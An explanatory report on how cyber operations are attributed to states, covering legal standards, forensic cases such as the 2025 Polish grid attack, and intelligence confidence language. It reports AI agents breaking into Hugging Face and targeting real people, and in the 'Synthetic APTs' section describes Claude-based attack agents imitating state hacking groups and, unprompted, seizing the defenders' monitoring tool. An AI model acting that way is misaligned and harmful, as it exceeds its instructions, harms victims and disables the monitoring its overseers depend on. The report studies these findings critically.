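# Evidentiary and legal standards for publicly attributing cyber operations to states, and how they apply to autonomous AI

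## What it means to blame a state for a cyber operation

In cyber security and international law, attribution means working out who is responsible for a cyber operation, meaning an intrusion, a theft of data or an act of sabotage carried out through computer networks. When the evidence points to a foreign state, a government sometimes accuses that state publicly. In doing so, it relies on forensic findings and intelligence, and it makes a diplomatic decision. It may or may not also be claiming that the other state broke international law. Each of these judgements has its own standard, so an accusation can be sound by one and weak by another.

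### Technical, political and legal attribution

Attribution is usually divided into technical, political and legal attribution. *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (Chen, Coco and colleagues, 2025), a report by a joint team of Chinese and European lawyers, uses this division, and several governments now use it too.

Technical attribution means using forensic and other evidence to identify the machines, people or group behind an operation. In its 2026 national position on international law and cyber activities, Slovenia lists the evidence investigators use: the malicious software, traces such as internet addresses and file fingerprints, and working habits that link one intrusion to another.

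Political attribution is a government's decision to name, usually in public, the state or group it holds responsible. Slovenia calls it "a public policy judgement" that weighs technical, intelligence and legal evidence and comes with a stated level of confidence. Chen and colleagues describe it as a declaration that often rests on intelligence or geopolitical assessment rather than a formal legal standard. The two descriptions differ on how much the decision depends on law, and governments probably differ on this in practice too.

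Legal attribution means treating conduct as a state's own under the international law of state responsibility. It is a legal conclusion, drawn from the facts, that the people who acted were connected to the state in a way the rules recognise.

An invented case shows how widely the three can differ. Intruders break into the network of a port in a country called Arden and wipe the software that schedules its cranes, so ships wait offshore for three days. Suspicion falls on a neighbour, Belmark.

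Suppose first that a security firm traces the intrusion to four men in an office in Belmark's capital and learns their names. Nobody can tell whether they work for anyone but themselves. Arden's government is negotiating a gas contract with Belmark and says nothing. This case involves only technical attribution.

Or suppose that the wiping destroyed the logs, so the security firm has no evidence. But Arden's intelligence service has a source who heard a Belmark minister boast about the port, and Arden's prime minister blames Belmark on television. This is a political attribution, but a lawyer would have little evidence for a legal one, because nobody knows which people or machines carried out the attack, and a boast does not show that officials ordered it.

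Or suppose that Arden never finds the intruders and never accuses anyone, but a year later Belmark's president announces that the operation was Belmark's own act and takes responsibility for it. International law treats conduct as a state's own if the state acknowledges and adopts it, though merely praising the conduct would probably not be enough. Belmark is now legally responsible for the operation, even though no forensic team traced it to anyone and no foreign government complained of it.

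The three kinds of attribution are seldom so distinct in real cases, and officials often move from one to another within a single press release. At the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026), Costa Rica's delegate asked states to develop practices that would help distinguish them.

### The two elements of a wrongful act

A state commits an internationally wrongful act when conduct is legally attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations, so attribution alone does not complete a legal case. This definition comes from the Articles on State Responsibility, which the International Law Commission, the United Nations body of legal experts that develops and codifies international law, completed in 2001. South Africa's delegate repeated it for cyber operations at the 2026 United Nations session. A state that commits such an act must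 stop it, may have to give assurances that it will not happen again, and owes full reparation for the injury.

Detailed legal tests determine when conduct counts as a state's own, and they are simplest to apply when a soldier or an intelligence officer carried out the operation. The requirement that the conduct breach an international obligation is easier to overlook, because an accusation sounds like a charge of lawbreaking even when it isn't one.

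Suppose the four men in the Arden example are serving officers of Belmark's military intelligence, so attribution is settled. They enter the port's network, look around for an hour, change nothing and leave. ComplexDiscovery's *NATO allies converge on the law of cyber operations* describes a 2026 survey of NATO members' published views by legal researchers Agnes Kasper and Karine Veersalu. They found that most allies would probably not regard an operation with negligible effects as a breach of sovereignty. On that view, Belmark carried out the intrusion and Arden can say so, but Belmark has not violated Arden's sovereignty.

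Suppose the officers now wipe the crane software. Slovenia counts even a temporary loss of functionality as a violation of sovereignty, but only if the operation was intended to cause such harm. ComplexDiscovery reports that the United Kingdom, with some support from the United States, treats sovereignty as a guiding principle and not as a rule that a state can break. A British lawyer would therefore have to find another obligation that Belmark had breached. One candidate is the ban on intervention, which covers only coercion, meaning depriving a state of control over matters that are its own to decide. Another is the ban on the use of force, which most states apply to a cyber operation by comparing its scale and effects with those of a conventional attack. Delaying ships for three days might well violate neither ban. So two friendly governments could agree on every fact about who wiped the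 software, sign the same statement, and still disagree about whether Belmark broke the law.

### What an accusation can lead to

An accuser may stop at the accusation or follow it with stronger action. The main options have different requirements for the accuser.

| Response | What it is | Does international law require attribution to a state? |
|---|---|---|
| Public statement | A government, alone or with allies, names the state or group it blames. | No |
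| Retorsion | A state does something unfriendly but lawful, such as expelling diplomats. | No |
| Sanctions | A government restricts named people, bodies or states, for example by freezing assets or banning travel. | No, unless the measure would break an obligation owed to the target state |
| Criminal charges | Prosecutors accuse named individuals of crimes under domestic law. | No |
| Countermeasures | An injured state does something otherwise unlawful, short of force, to make the responsible state comply with its obligations. | Yes, together with a breach |
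| Self-defence | A state uses force in answer to an armed attack. | Yes where the target is a state; states disagree about attacks by independent groups |

The rows differ in whether the response would be lawful even if the other state had done nothing wrong. A state may expel a diplomat without proving anything. Slovenia would also classify limiting another state's access to servers on Slovenian territory as retorsion. A government that takes only such measures does not legally have to show that the other state committed a wrongful act, which helps explain how it can accuse a state without naming the rule that state broke.

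Countermeasures are different because the victim state does something that would otherwise be unlawful. Arden might, for instance, suspend a transport treaty with Belmark. If Belmark was behind the wiping and the wiping was unlawful, the suspension can be justified. If Arden has blamed the wrong country, it has broken the treaty without justification. Chen and colleagues insist that political attribution cannot by itself justify countermeasures, which presuppose a wrongful act legally attributable to the state they target.

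Slovenia, as is typical, also requires countermeasures to be proportionate to the injury and, as far as possible, reversible. The injured state must normally give notice of the measures it intends and call on the other state to comply, though Slovenia would allow urgent measures without warning.

Self-defence requires a higher level of harm, amounting to an armed attack. Slovenia gives the example of a cyber operation against air-traffic control that causes a crash, and accepts that a series of smaller operations could together amount to an armed attack. Most NATO allies that have published a view treat an armed attack as more serious than an ordinary use of force. The United States does not distinguish between them, according to ComplexDiscovery, and so has a lower threshold for responding with force. Very few cyber operations come close to either threshold.

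Necessity is the only legal excuse for an otherwise unlawful response that does not require first establishing which state, if any, is to blame. Under this narrow doctrine, a state may depart from an obligation if that is the only way to protect an essential interest, such as its electricity grid or water supply, against a grave and imminent peril.

### The texts behind the rules

No treaty tells governments how to attribute a cyber operation. They work from several kinds of text whose authority varies a good deal.

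The Articles on State Responsibility carry the most weight. They are not a treaty, but courts and states largely accept them as a statement of customary law, which arises from what states do in the belief that they are legally bound to do it. Chen and colleagues cite United Nations compilations that found 163 cases referring to the Articles between 2001 and January 2016, and a further 88 decisions in the April 2025 compilation alone. The Articles allow for special rules in particular fields, but it is disputed whether any special rule of attribution exists for cyber operations, so the general rules apply by default.

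The Tallinn Manual applies those general rules, and much other law, to cyber operations in detail. It is hosted by the Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE), a NATO-accredited research and training centre in Tallinn. The first edition, published in 2013, covered the gravest operations, those that amount to force or take place in war. The second, written by nineteen international lawyers and published in 2017, added everyday incidents below that level and examined state responsibility at length. The manual is not binding, and the CCDCOE says it represents only its authors' views, not those of NATO or any state. It still has considerable influence. Slovenia, for example, calls it "non-binding expert commentary" but cites it in many footnotes.

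A third edition of the Tallinn Manual is in preparation. In 2021 the CCDCOE invited experts around the world to propose revisions that reflected what states had said and done since the 2017 edition. Michael Schmitt, who directed that edition, agreed to direct the new one. Work was still under way in June 2025, when the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *Professor Philippa Webb and Harriet Moynihan contribute to Tallinn Manual* (2025) announced new text on the peaceful settlement of disputes. Governments still cite the 2017 edition.

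At the United Nations, progress has been slower and more political. *International law* (Gronke and Steinbrecher, 2026) traces it through a series of expert groups made up of government nominees. In 2013, one such group recognised for the first time that international law, and the UN Charter in particular, applies to states' use of information technology. The 2015 group listed central principles, including sovereign equality, non-intervention and the ban on force. The 2016–2017 group ended without agreement, partly because its members disagreed over how the law applies. Two reports followed in 2021. The one from another expert group was more detailed, but the one from a working group open to every member state had more political weight because all member states had agreed to it.

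These reports are not treaties, and they establish that the law applies much more firmly than they establish how it applies. A second working group sat from 2021 to 2025, and a permanent forum, the Global Mechanism, has since replaced it. The members remain split. Russia and a few co-sponsors have proposed a new convention, and China, Iran and others are sympathetic, while the European Union, Australia, Japan and many others emphasize applying existing law.

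According to the Lieber Institute's *Noteworthy Releases of International Cyber Law Positions* (2020), only states can authoritatively clarify the grey zone in this area of law, through their actions and public positions. Cyber operations are mostly secret, so a published position is often the only evidence of how a government interprets the rules.

The first such paper appeared in 2012, but they became common only from 2018 or 2019. The United Nations' *Official compendium of voluntary national contributions* (2021) collected views from members of that year's expert group. By 2025, when Kasper addressed the Council of Europe's committee of legal advisers, 35 states and two international organisations had published positions. *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices* (Khotcholava, 2026) gives the latest count, 37 states.

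The European Union gave a much larger number at the 2026 United Nations session, saying that over 100 states had published positions "either individually or collectively". The difference comes from two joint texts of 2024, the European Union's declaration and the African Union's common position, each issued on behalf of all members. Among NATO's 32 allies, ComplexDiscovery counts 17 with a paper of their own, and 27 if the European declaration is included. The count of individual positions is more useful for predicting how a particular government would judge a particular operation. Kasper and Veersalu warn that the positions vary in detail and that silence on an issue is not agreement.

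Most of the national papers come from richer countries, partly because of staffing. Kiribati's delegate told the 2026 United Nations session that the country had sent three people, and that one of them, the officer who would draft its position, was "also the officer who must do everything else".

### Operations that no person chose

All of these standards were developed with human actors in mind, and the open question at each stage is whether those people can be linked to a state. Investigators look for people's working habits. A minister who names a state is claiming that its officials ordered the operation, paid for it, or let it happen. Lawyers applying the law of state responsibility start with what people did and ask how those people were related to a government. Prosecutors need a defendant, and Slovenia looks for an intention to cause harm when it assesses whether an operation breached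 sovereignty.

Chen and colleagues note that AI systems may now act with little or no direct human intervention, which obscures the human agency that state responsibility has traditionally depended on. The problem became real in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and agents run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, targeted real people and software projects. If an AI system chose the harmful act itself, and no state ordered or intended it, it is unclear what a government could attribute, and to whom.

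## From digital traces to a named actor

Technical attribution involves several separate inferences. Investigators decide which traces on the victim's machines belong to one intruder, compare that intruder with hackers they already know, try to identify the people or organisation responsible, and then ask whether they work for a state. Files and network logs matter most early on, while informants and intercepted messages matter most near the end. An opponent can fake almost all of this evidence, though some kinds are harder to fake than others.

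### From the victim's machines to a cluster of activity

Sometimes nobody notices an intrusion at first. On 29 December 2025 a steam turbine stopped at a Polish plant that supplies heat to about 50,000 people. Contractors were doing maintenance there, so the plant blamed them and reported the stoppage for information only. But the national computer emergency team, CERT Polska, knew that hackers had hit other Polish energy sites that day, so it opened an investigation.

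CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) describes an investigation that worked backwards from the damage for more than three months. The intruder had wrecked the controller used to get in, and the plant's own repairs had erased the logs on other machines. Investigators recovered some evidence from a cellular router at a wind farm. The intruder had reset it to factory settings, but its older software preserved the login records.

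Investigators group such traces into a cluster, a set of intrusions, tools and servers they believe to be one actor's work. The Polish attacks of that day also struck at least 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturer, and a larger heat and power plant serving nearly half a million customers. CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) attributes the attacks it covers to a single actor. Analysts had found the same file-destroying program, DynoWiper, at a renewable energy site and at the larger plant, as well as logins at several victims that involved the same compromised server.

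Evidence of this kind is fairly easy to fake. An attacker can give a program any compilation date. CERT Polska gave that warning when it reported the dates in DynoWiper, but added that they fitted the likely order of events. Server locations can be misleading too. One server the intruders used belonged to a children's programming school in Vladivostok, and ESET, a Slovak security company, thinks the intruders had probably broken into it. Another attacker could have done the same to make an attack look Russian.

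Analysts also look at an intruder's working hours, which may suggest a time zone or a national holiday. At the smaller plant, the intruder scanned the network on a Sunday and connected to three controllers on Christmas Day. The Christmas activity is consistent with a Russian operator, because 25 December is not a public holiday in Russia, but the Sunday scan falls outside normal office hours. A patient attacker can also imitate another country's schedule.

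Even when a cluster is convincing, it can be unclear whether some activity belongs to it. Intruders were in the larger plant's network between March and July 2025 and again late in the year, but CERT Polska could not fully confirm that the same actor was responsible both times.

### From a cluster to a known group

Security companies track hacking groups and give them names. Researchers at Symantec, Novetta, BAE and elsewhere used the name "Lazarus Group" for the hackers who attacked Sony Pictures and Bangladesh's central bank, according to the IELR Blog. Each company sees different victims and draws its own boundaries between groups, so one group can have several names. The group Cisco calls Static Tundra is Berserk Bear to CrowdStrike, Ghost Blizzard to Microsoft and Dragonfly to Symantec.

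To match a new cluster with a known group, analysts compare code, servers and habits. Shared code is good evidence if it is unusual and has never leaked, but poor evidence if anyone can download it, as with several tools that the Polish intruders used. Analysts call the habits "tactics, techniques and procedures". MITRE, an American non-profit, catalogues them in ATT&CK, which has a page for each known group listing the techniques that researchers have seen it use.

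A skilled attacker can fake a match with another group's malware. In 2018, malware called Olympic Destroyer struck the organisers of the Winter Olympics in South Korea. ESET attributes it to Sandworm, a Russian group, but the malware's makers had copied hidden compiler data from a program by Lazarus, a North Korean group, which made it look North Korean. The security company Kaspersky caught the forgery because the data did not fit the code around it.

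A genuine match may also cover only part of an operation. In 2025 ESET confirmed that a group called UAC-0099 had broken into targets in Ukraine and handed them to Sandworm. An investigator who saw only the break-in, or only what followed, would have identified only one of the two groups.

### From a group to people, and from people to a state

A hacking group's name is a label assigned by researchers, and identifying the people behind it takes evidence that usually isn't on the victim's machines. Hackers register email addresses and rent servers, and occasionally one of them uses the same account for an attack and for personal matters. A court can order the provider to hand over its records. Intelligence services can intercept messages or recruit someone inside the group.

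Each of these sources can be unreliable for a different reason. Hackers invent names and take over strangers' accounts. People who suspect that someone is listening can stage a conversation, and an informant can lie or pass on gossip. Even genuine account records show only who had access to an account, and someone else may have been typing.

France published an inference of this kind in July 2026. The French Foreign Ministry's *Statement of attribution to Russia of malicious cyber activities targeting France* (2026) tied the hacking activity known as Turla to Unit 61240 of the 16th Centre of Russia's Federal Security Service (FSB). According to The Record's *Russia's FSB blamed for Poland grid attack*, an accompanying technical report named two Russian companies that had allegedly supported the unit.

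If the hackers are serving officers, an investigator needs little more evidence to name the state, although it may stay unclear how senior an official approved the operation. Company employees and criminals are harder to link to a state, because investigators then need evidence of orders, payment or supervision. For example, in *UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new sanctions*, from the same month, the UK government accuses a unit of Russian military intelligence, the GRU, of working with a company called IMPULS to recruit hackers from universities. Malware would not reveal such an arrangement, so somebody has to obtain the company's records or messages, or talk to a person who knows about it.

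### The complaint against Park Jin Hyok

In September 2018, American prosecutors made most of such a chain public by unsealing a criminal complaint against Park Jin Hyok, a North Korean programmer. The US Department of Justice's *North Korean Regime-Backed Programmer Charged With Conspiracy to Conduct Multiple Cyber Attacks* describes Park as a member of Lazarus and of a conspiracy behind three attacks: the destructive attack on Sony Pictures in 2014, the theft of $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank in 2016, and WannaCry, a program that locked computers in more than 150 countries in 2017 and demanded payment.

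An affidavit by FBI agent Nathan Shields set out the evidence. The FBI had used about 100 search warrants, covering roughly 1,000 email and social media accounts. It had also sent about 85 formal requests for evidence to foreign countries, according to TechTarget's *Lazarus Group hacker charged in Wannacry Sony attacks*.

| Inference | Main evidence in the complaint | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
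| Traces to one cluster | Malware from Sony, the banks and an early WannaCry shared an unusual data table for disguising network traffic. | Whether one team wrote the code or several teams passed it around |
| Cluster to Lazarus | The code and servers matched those in private researchers' earlier reports. | Little, because researchers had defined Lazarus by some of these same attacks |
| Lazarus to Park | Accounts in the name "Kim Hyon Woo", which the hackers used, had many connections with accounts belonging to Park and Park's employer. | What Park personally did |
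| Park to the North Korean state | Park's employer was an alleged government front, the hackers used North Korean internet addresses, and some targets had offended the government. | Who ordered the attacks |

Governments and companies had already linked most of the attacks to North Korea through shared code and servers, as SecurityWeek pointed out. The complaint added account evidence, which showed security mistakes that led to an individual. "Kim Hyon Woo" was probably an invented person, but Park was real. He had worked for a company called Chosun Expo at its offices in China, and the FBI had a photograph of him that the company had sent to a customer. The Kim Hyon Woo and Chosun Expo accounts shared access to an encrypted file and used some of the same internet addresses, and Chosun Expo accounts had the Kim Hyon Woo addresses saved in their contacts.

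All this evidence would be a strange coincidence if the hackers had nothing to do with Chosun Expo. The evidence that Park personally took part is good but weaker, because several people may have shared the invented identity. The affidavit's account of Park's movements also ends with Park's return to North Korea in 2014, shortly before the attack on Sony.

The evidence against the state is thinner. Prosecutors alleged that Chosun Expo was a front connected to Lab 110, a part of North Korean military intelligence. They also pointed out that Sony had made *The Interview*, a comedy about killing Kim Jong Un. But the affidavit quotes no order from a North Korean official and traces no government payment for any of the attacks.

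The conclusion is still very likely right. North Korea's government decides who may use the internet, and it is hard to imagine a private gang robbing central banks from there for years without permission. But that argument depends on how tightly the government controls the country. The same kind of account records from a software company in Brazil would identify the hackers but provide almost no evidence that Brazil's government was involved. Park has never stood trial, so no court has tested the evidence or the argument.

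### Two Russian services and one attack on Poland

The Polish case went wrong, or at least became contentious, when analysts matched a cluster to a known group. In January 2026 ESET (2026) attributed the attack with medium confidence to Sandworm, which researchers commonly identify with Unit 74455 of the GRU. Dragos, an American company that specialises in industrial systems, helped respond to one of the incidents. Its report, *Poland Power Grid Attack Targets Distributed Energy Facilities*, attributes the attack with moderate confidence to a group the company calls ELECTRUM, which overlaps with Sandworm.

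On 30 January, CERT Polska published a different attribution. Its analysts had studied the hacked servers and routers the intruders worked through, and used commercial network traffic records to find more. The way these machines communicated largely matched what Cisco and the FBI had published about Static Tundra, a cluster linked to the FSB.

ESET relied mainly on the malware, comparing DynoWiper with ZOV, a data-wiping program found at a Ukrainian financial institution in November 2025. ESET attributes ZOV to Sandworm with high confidence. Both programs skip certain system folders and save time by overwriting only parts of larger files. The attackers also spread both through Group Policy, a Windows feature for managing an organisation's computers centrally. They used scripts that did much the same job, though ESET acknowledged that the scripts' code was not strongly similar.

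CERT Polska also saw a resemblance between DynoWiper and older Sandworm programs, but judged it too weak to support an attribution. The two teams mostly agreed about what the code looked like but disagreed about how strongly a general resemblance counts as evidence.

ESET also argued from past behaviour. Sandworm had long spied on Polish energy companies, and ESET knew of no other group that had recently used data-wiping malware in the European Union. This kind of reasoning fails when a group does something new, which is what happened according to CERT Polska. It attributed the attack to Static Tundra, a group that no one had publicly linked to a destructive attack before.

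The teams had also seen different parts of the operation. ESET's software was running at one of the victims and blocked DynoWiper there, so ESET knew the malware well but could not see how the intruders had got in. It therefore attributed only the data-wiping and acknowledged that another group might have carried out the earlier stages. The two findings would be compatible if the FSB's hackers had gained access for the GRU's. CERT Polska's evidence makes that less likely, because it found the FSB-linked infrastructure both in the break-ins and in the connections that the intruders used to deploy the wipers. However, CERT Polska could not rule out that Sandworm took some part.

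In June 2026 a Polish trade article, *Coraz więcej rosyjskich i chińskich cyberataków na Polskę*, reported that ESET's latest survey of hacking groups still linked DynoWiper to Sandworm with moderate confidence. A month later the United Kingdom and EU member states blamed the FSB's Centre 16. The UK announcement gave no evidence for the attribution, though according to Holyrood the government treated Centre 16 and Static Tundra as the same group. The EU's statement, EEAS's *Cyber / Russia*, holds Centre 16 responsible for sabotage at Polish heat and power plants and does not discuss Sandworm. The governments may have had their own intelligence or accepted CERT Polska's analysis, but an outsider cannot tell which.

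The public evidence points more to the FSB than to the GRU, because the infrastructure links more of the operation together than the malware does. Which service was responsible matters if a government wants to sanction the right officers, but much less if it wants to accuse Russia, since both services are Russian. Investigators can be fairly sure which state a group belongs to even when they are unsure which group it is.

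### AI agents that imitate known hackers

A language model probably wrote most of LazyWiper, a script that destroyed files at the manufacturer in the Polish attacks. CERT Polska found no distinctive features in it to compare and concluded that it was useless for attribution.

*Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches et al., 2026) examines what happens to attribution when an AI system carries out the whole intrusion. (An APT, or "advanced persistent threat", is the industry's term for a skilled and usually state-backed hacking group.) The researchers told agents running on Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, to behave like one of five known groups, using instructions from MITRE's public pages.

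Each imitated group attacked two practice networks, one modelled on a technology company and the other on a hospital organisation and a government agency. An AI defender had a 30-minute head start. The researchers used two defender models, for 20 runs in all. The attackers won all ten runs on the company network, taking over between two and twelve machines each time. They won none on the hospital and government network, where internal barriers kept them near the edge.

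The researchers listed the techniques in each run and measured precision, the share of those techniques that also appear in the imitated group's MITRE profile. Precision ranged from 55% to 80% on the company network.

| Imitated group | Usual attribution | Observed techniques found in its profile | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| APT29 | Russia's foreign intelligence service | 33 of 41 | 80% |
| APT28 | GRU Unit 26165 | 32 of 45 | 71% |
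| APT41 | Chinese state-sponsored group | 27 of 42 | 64% |
| APT44 (Sandworm) | GRU Unit 74455 | 25 of 42 | 60% |
| Lazarus | North Korean military intelligence | 21 of 38 | 55% |

By a second measure, however, the agents used only 4% to 34% of the techniques in a group's profile that were possible on the practice networks.

The researchers compared the techniques across runs to judge whether a defender could tell the five imitations apart. Every run began with the same scanning and password guessing. Differences appeared later, and only in attacks that got far enough. For example, the APT28 imitation logged in with stolen password hashes. In eight of the ten runs on the company network, the agents took over Velociraptor, the defenders' monitoring tool, and sent their commands through it, although none of the instructions had mentioned doing this.

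The precision figures do not support Balassone and colleagues' conclusion that anyone with access to such a model could now pass for a state's hackers. Many groups steal passwords and move between machines in similar ways, so a run meant to look like Lazarus might match APT28's profile just as well. The main results do not include that comparison, a run by an agent with no group to imitate, or a test in which analysts guess the group without being told which one was imitated. The agents also wrote no custom malware and made no attempt to cover their tracks, and an investigator would want to look at both before naming Sandworm or Lazarus.

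The finding that the imitations resembled one another is stronger, and it raises nearly the opposite worry, that analysts would see a generic AI intruder and have no idea who had sent it. Some of the resemblance must come from the setup, because every attacker had the same model, tools and starting point. The researchers acknowledge both this and the small sample, which covered five of the more than 140 groups in MITRE's catalogue.

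The researchers declare no competing interests, but most of them have a commercial stake in the subject. Several work for Alias Robotics, which built the agent software and one of the defender models. Another works for CYBER RANGES, which supplied the practice networks. A partial check reproduced the signatures of two groups with different agent software, but that software came from PurpleAILAB, where two more of the researchers work. These ties don't make the results wrong, but a team without them should repeat the experiment.

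Technique was already weak evidence for naming a group, and the study is a reason to give it even less weight. It remains useful for connecting one intrusion with another and for suggesting suspects. The experiment did not test other kinds of evidence. Its practice networks had no connection to the internet, so the agents never had to rent a server, register an email address or route their traffic through a hacked router. Traces of such activity led the FBI to Park and CERT Polska to the FSB. A real attacker who uses an AI agent will still leave some of these traces, and may also leave records with the agent's developer.

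## How intelligence agencies state their confidence

ESET and Dragos attributed the Polish attack with "medium" and "moderate" confidence. Intelligence agencies also use these terms and have written rules for them. The rules distinguish likelihood, which is how probable a judgement is, from confidence, which is how good the evidence and reasoning behind it are. Public accusations often give only one of the two or conflate them, which makes it hard to tell how sure the accuser is.

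### Likelihood and confidence

Suppose two analysts in Arden both put the chance that Belmark wiped the port's software at 70%. One has read dozens of intercepted messages, most of which point to Belmark. The other has a single informant whose story nobody has checked. They agree on the likelihood, but the first analyst has much more confidence in it. One more intercepted message would barely change the first analyst's estimate, but another informant could move the second analyst's to 30% or 95%. A minister who hears only "70%" doesn't know whether it's worth waiting a month for more evidence before accusing anyone.

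The American and British governments both publish the words their analysts should use for likelihood. The American list is in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the country's intelligence agencies. The British list, called the Probability Yardstick, is in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025). The table compares the Yardstick with the current text of the directive.

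| US terms (two interchangeable sets) | US range | UK term | UK range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance / remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | Above 0% to about 5% |
| Very unlikely / highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | About 10–20% |
| Unlikely / improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | About 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance / roughly even odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | About 40% to just under 50% |
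| Likely / probable | 55–80% | Likely or probable | About 55–75% |
| Very likely / highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | About 80–90% |
| Almost certain / nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | About 95% to just under 100% |

Adjacent American ranges share an end point, so an analyst could call an 80% judgement either "likely" or "very likely". The British ranges have gaps between them, so no term covers a judgement of 78%. The figures in both are only approximate. The UK government prefers words to percentages because most intelligence judgements don't come from quantitative data, and a percentage would make them look too precise.

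The US and UK vocabularies differ most in the middle of the probability scale. US agencies would call an event with a 40% probability "unlikely", while UK agencies would call it a "realistic possibility", which a minister might well find more alarming.

Analysts rate their confidence as high, moderate or low, without percentages. Directive 203 does not define these levels. The fullest American definitions come from the National Intelligence Council, which drafts assessments on behalf of the US agencies and often prints its definitions at the back. In the council's *Foreign Threats to the 2020 US Federal Elections* (2021), high confidence generally means consistent, high-quality reporting from several sources, with few gaps and few assumptions. The analysts must also have considered alternatives and found little potential for deception, which is hard to rule out in cyber cases because evidence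 can be forged, as it was in Olympic Destroyer.

Moderate confidence generally means the information is credible and plausible but lacks the quality or corroboration for a higher rating. Low confidence means the information is fragmentary, old, poorly corroborated or from questionable sources. The National Intelligence Council warns that even a high-confidence judgement "might be wrong".

British analysts choose among the same three ratings by considering their information, how rigorously they have analysed it, and how complex and changeable the subject is. The last criterion matters more for forecasts than for attribution, which concerns past events, though new evidence can still overturn an attribution.

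The likelihood and confidence scales are separate but not independent. The National Intelligence University (2024), the American intelligence agencies' own college, illustrates this with two imaginary countries in an internal paper written around 2019 and later released by the government. An analyst can sensibly say, with moderate confidence, that Sylvania will probably invade Freedonia. But it makes no sense to call the invasion almost certain and express low confidence in that judgment, because weak evidence can't justify near-certainty.

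The paper's main criticism is that agencies agreed on the three confidence levels but not on the criteria for assigning them. All gave the most weight to the quality of the sources, and some also considered the assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the risk of deception. Analysts seemed to choose "moderate" by default for most products. If that is still true, readers learn fairly little from a published judgment of "moderate confidence".

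In 1976 the Defense Intelligence Agency tried using percentages for likelihood and letters for the analyst's confidence in the sources, but it dropped the experiment. Since 2015, Directive 203 has barred analysts from putting a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence, because senior officials had found the combination confusing. The National Intelligence University found that the confusion continued despite the rule.

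### How readers turn the words into numbers

Official ranges help only if readers know them or would have guessed something similar. Sherman Kent's *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) shows what can happen otherwise. Kent, an early leader of American intelligence analysis, had helped to write a 1951 estimate that called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". When a State Department official later asked what the phrase meant, Kent put the odds at about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the official, who had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20–80 to 80–20.

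Psychologists have since measured such differences in experiments. In one, several hundred Americans gave the numerical meaning of phrases used by the international climate panel, and the researchers used two methods to turn the answers into a new range for each phrase. The panel used "very likely" to mean a probability above 90%, but the answers of the 347 people who judged that phrase produced ranges of 65–100% by one method and 75–100% by the other. The researchers then tested the new ranges on readers in Britain and Australia, of whom 177 and 217 respectively judged "very likely". The new ranges matched these readers' understanding better than the official ones did.

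The same team ran a comparable test with intelligence language. Again, ranges based on how people actually use the phrases worked better than the official vocabularies that the National Intelligence Council and Britain's Defence Intelligence used at the time. This is decent evidence that an agency can't set the meaning of a phrase just by defining it. It is weaker evidence against the current British yardstick, because the UK government says it used academic research to choose terms and ranges close to an average reader's understanding.

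Judging by the climate figures, some readers of a public accusation will probably infer less certainty than the agency intends. Someone who thinks "very likely" can mean 70% will underestimate the confidence behind an American accusation that uses the phrase, since Directive 203 sets its minimum at 80%. Agencies could fix much of this by printing the range next to the phrase. Classified assessments and their declassified versions sometimes include a chart of the ranges, but ministers' press releases rarely do.

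### "Almost certainly responsible"

British accusations have often used the highest probability range on the yardstick. In October 2018 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, assessed "with high confidence" that the GRU was "almost certainly responsible" for several operations. These included the BadRabbit ransomware, the theft of athletes' medical files from the World Anti-Doping Agency, and the 2016 hack of the US Democratic National Committee.

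By the current yardstick, "almost certainly" means a probability of about 95% or more, and "high confidence" means that the evidence for that figure is good. The sentence is therefore unusually informative, although an American analyst would have had to state the probability and the confidence level in separate sentences. But it covers only the cyber centre's assessment, which named the GRU. The British government then judged, from that assessment and the wider context, that the Kremlin was responsible.

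American analysts use the phrase too. The National Intelligence Council wrote in *Foreign Threats to US Elections After Voting Ends in 2024* that cyber actors from Iran's Revolutionary Guards were "almost certainly responsible" for a website that carried death threats against American election officials in December 2020.

American accusations, though, often include a confidence level but no likelihood. The best-known example is the January 2017 report by the CIA, the FBI and the National Security Agency (NSA) on Russian interference in the 2016 presidential election. The public version appears in the US Intelligence Community's *Background to Assessing Russian Activities and Intentions in Recent US Elections* (2017). The agencies assessed "with high confidence" that the GRU had released stolen material through a website called DCLeaks and through Guccifer 2.0, who claimed to be an independent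 Romanian hacker. They also had high confidence that Vladimir Putin had ordered an influence campaign.

None of these sentences gives the probability of the judgement. "We assess" only marks what follows as a judgement. By the official definitions, "high confidence" describes the evidence, so an analyst can have high confidence that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. High confidence in good evidence might support a probability of 85% or 98%, which fall in different bands under Directive 203. Most readers probably take "high confidence" to mean "very probable", and in these cases the analysts probably did think the judgements were very probable.

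### One judgement at two levels of confidence

The three agencies had different levels of confidence in one finding in the 2017 report, that Putin and the Russian government had "aspired" to improve Donald Trump's chances of winning. The CIA and FBI had high confidence in it, while the NSA had moderate confidence.

The CIA's internal *Tradecraft Review of the 2016 Intelligence Community Assessment on Russian Election Interference*, published in 2025, supported the NSA's position. It covers the most highly classified version of the assessment, which the agencies finished in December 2016. An annex to that version said that high confidence generally needed high-quality information from multiple sources, yet the assessment emphasised one secret CIA report for this finding.

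The first draft combined three Russian goals in one finding: undermining faith in American democracy, denigrating Hillary Clinton, and helping Trump. Several good sources supported the first two, and everyone at the drafting meeting on 19 December was comfortable with high confidence in those. The NSA and a few others objected to the third because it had few sources and little corroboration, and because another interpretation was possible. The drafters then made it a separate judgement. If they had kept the combined finding, the third goal would have been rated high confidence because of the evidence for the other two.

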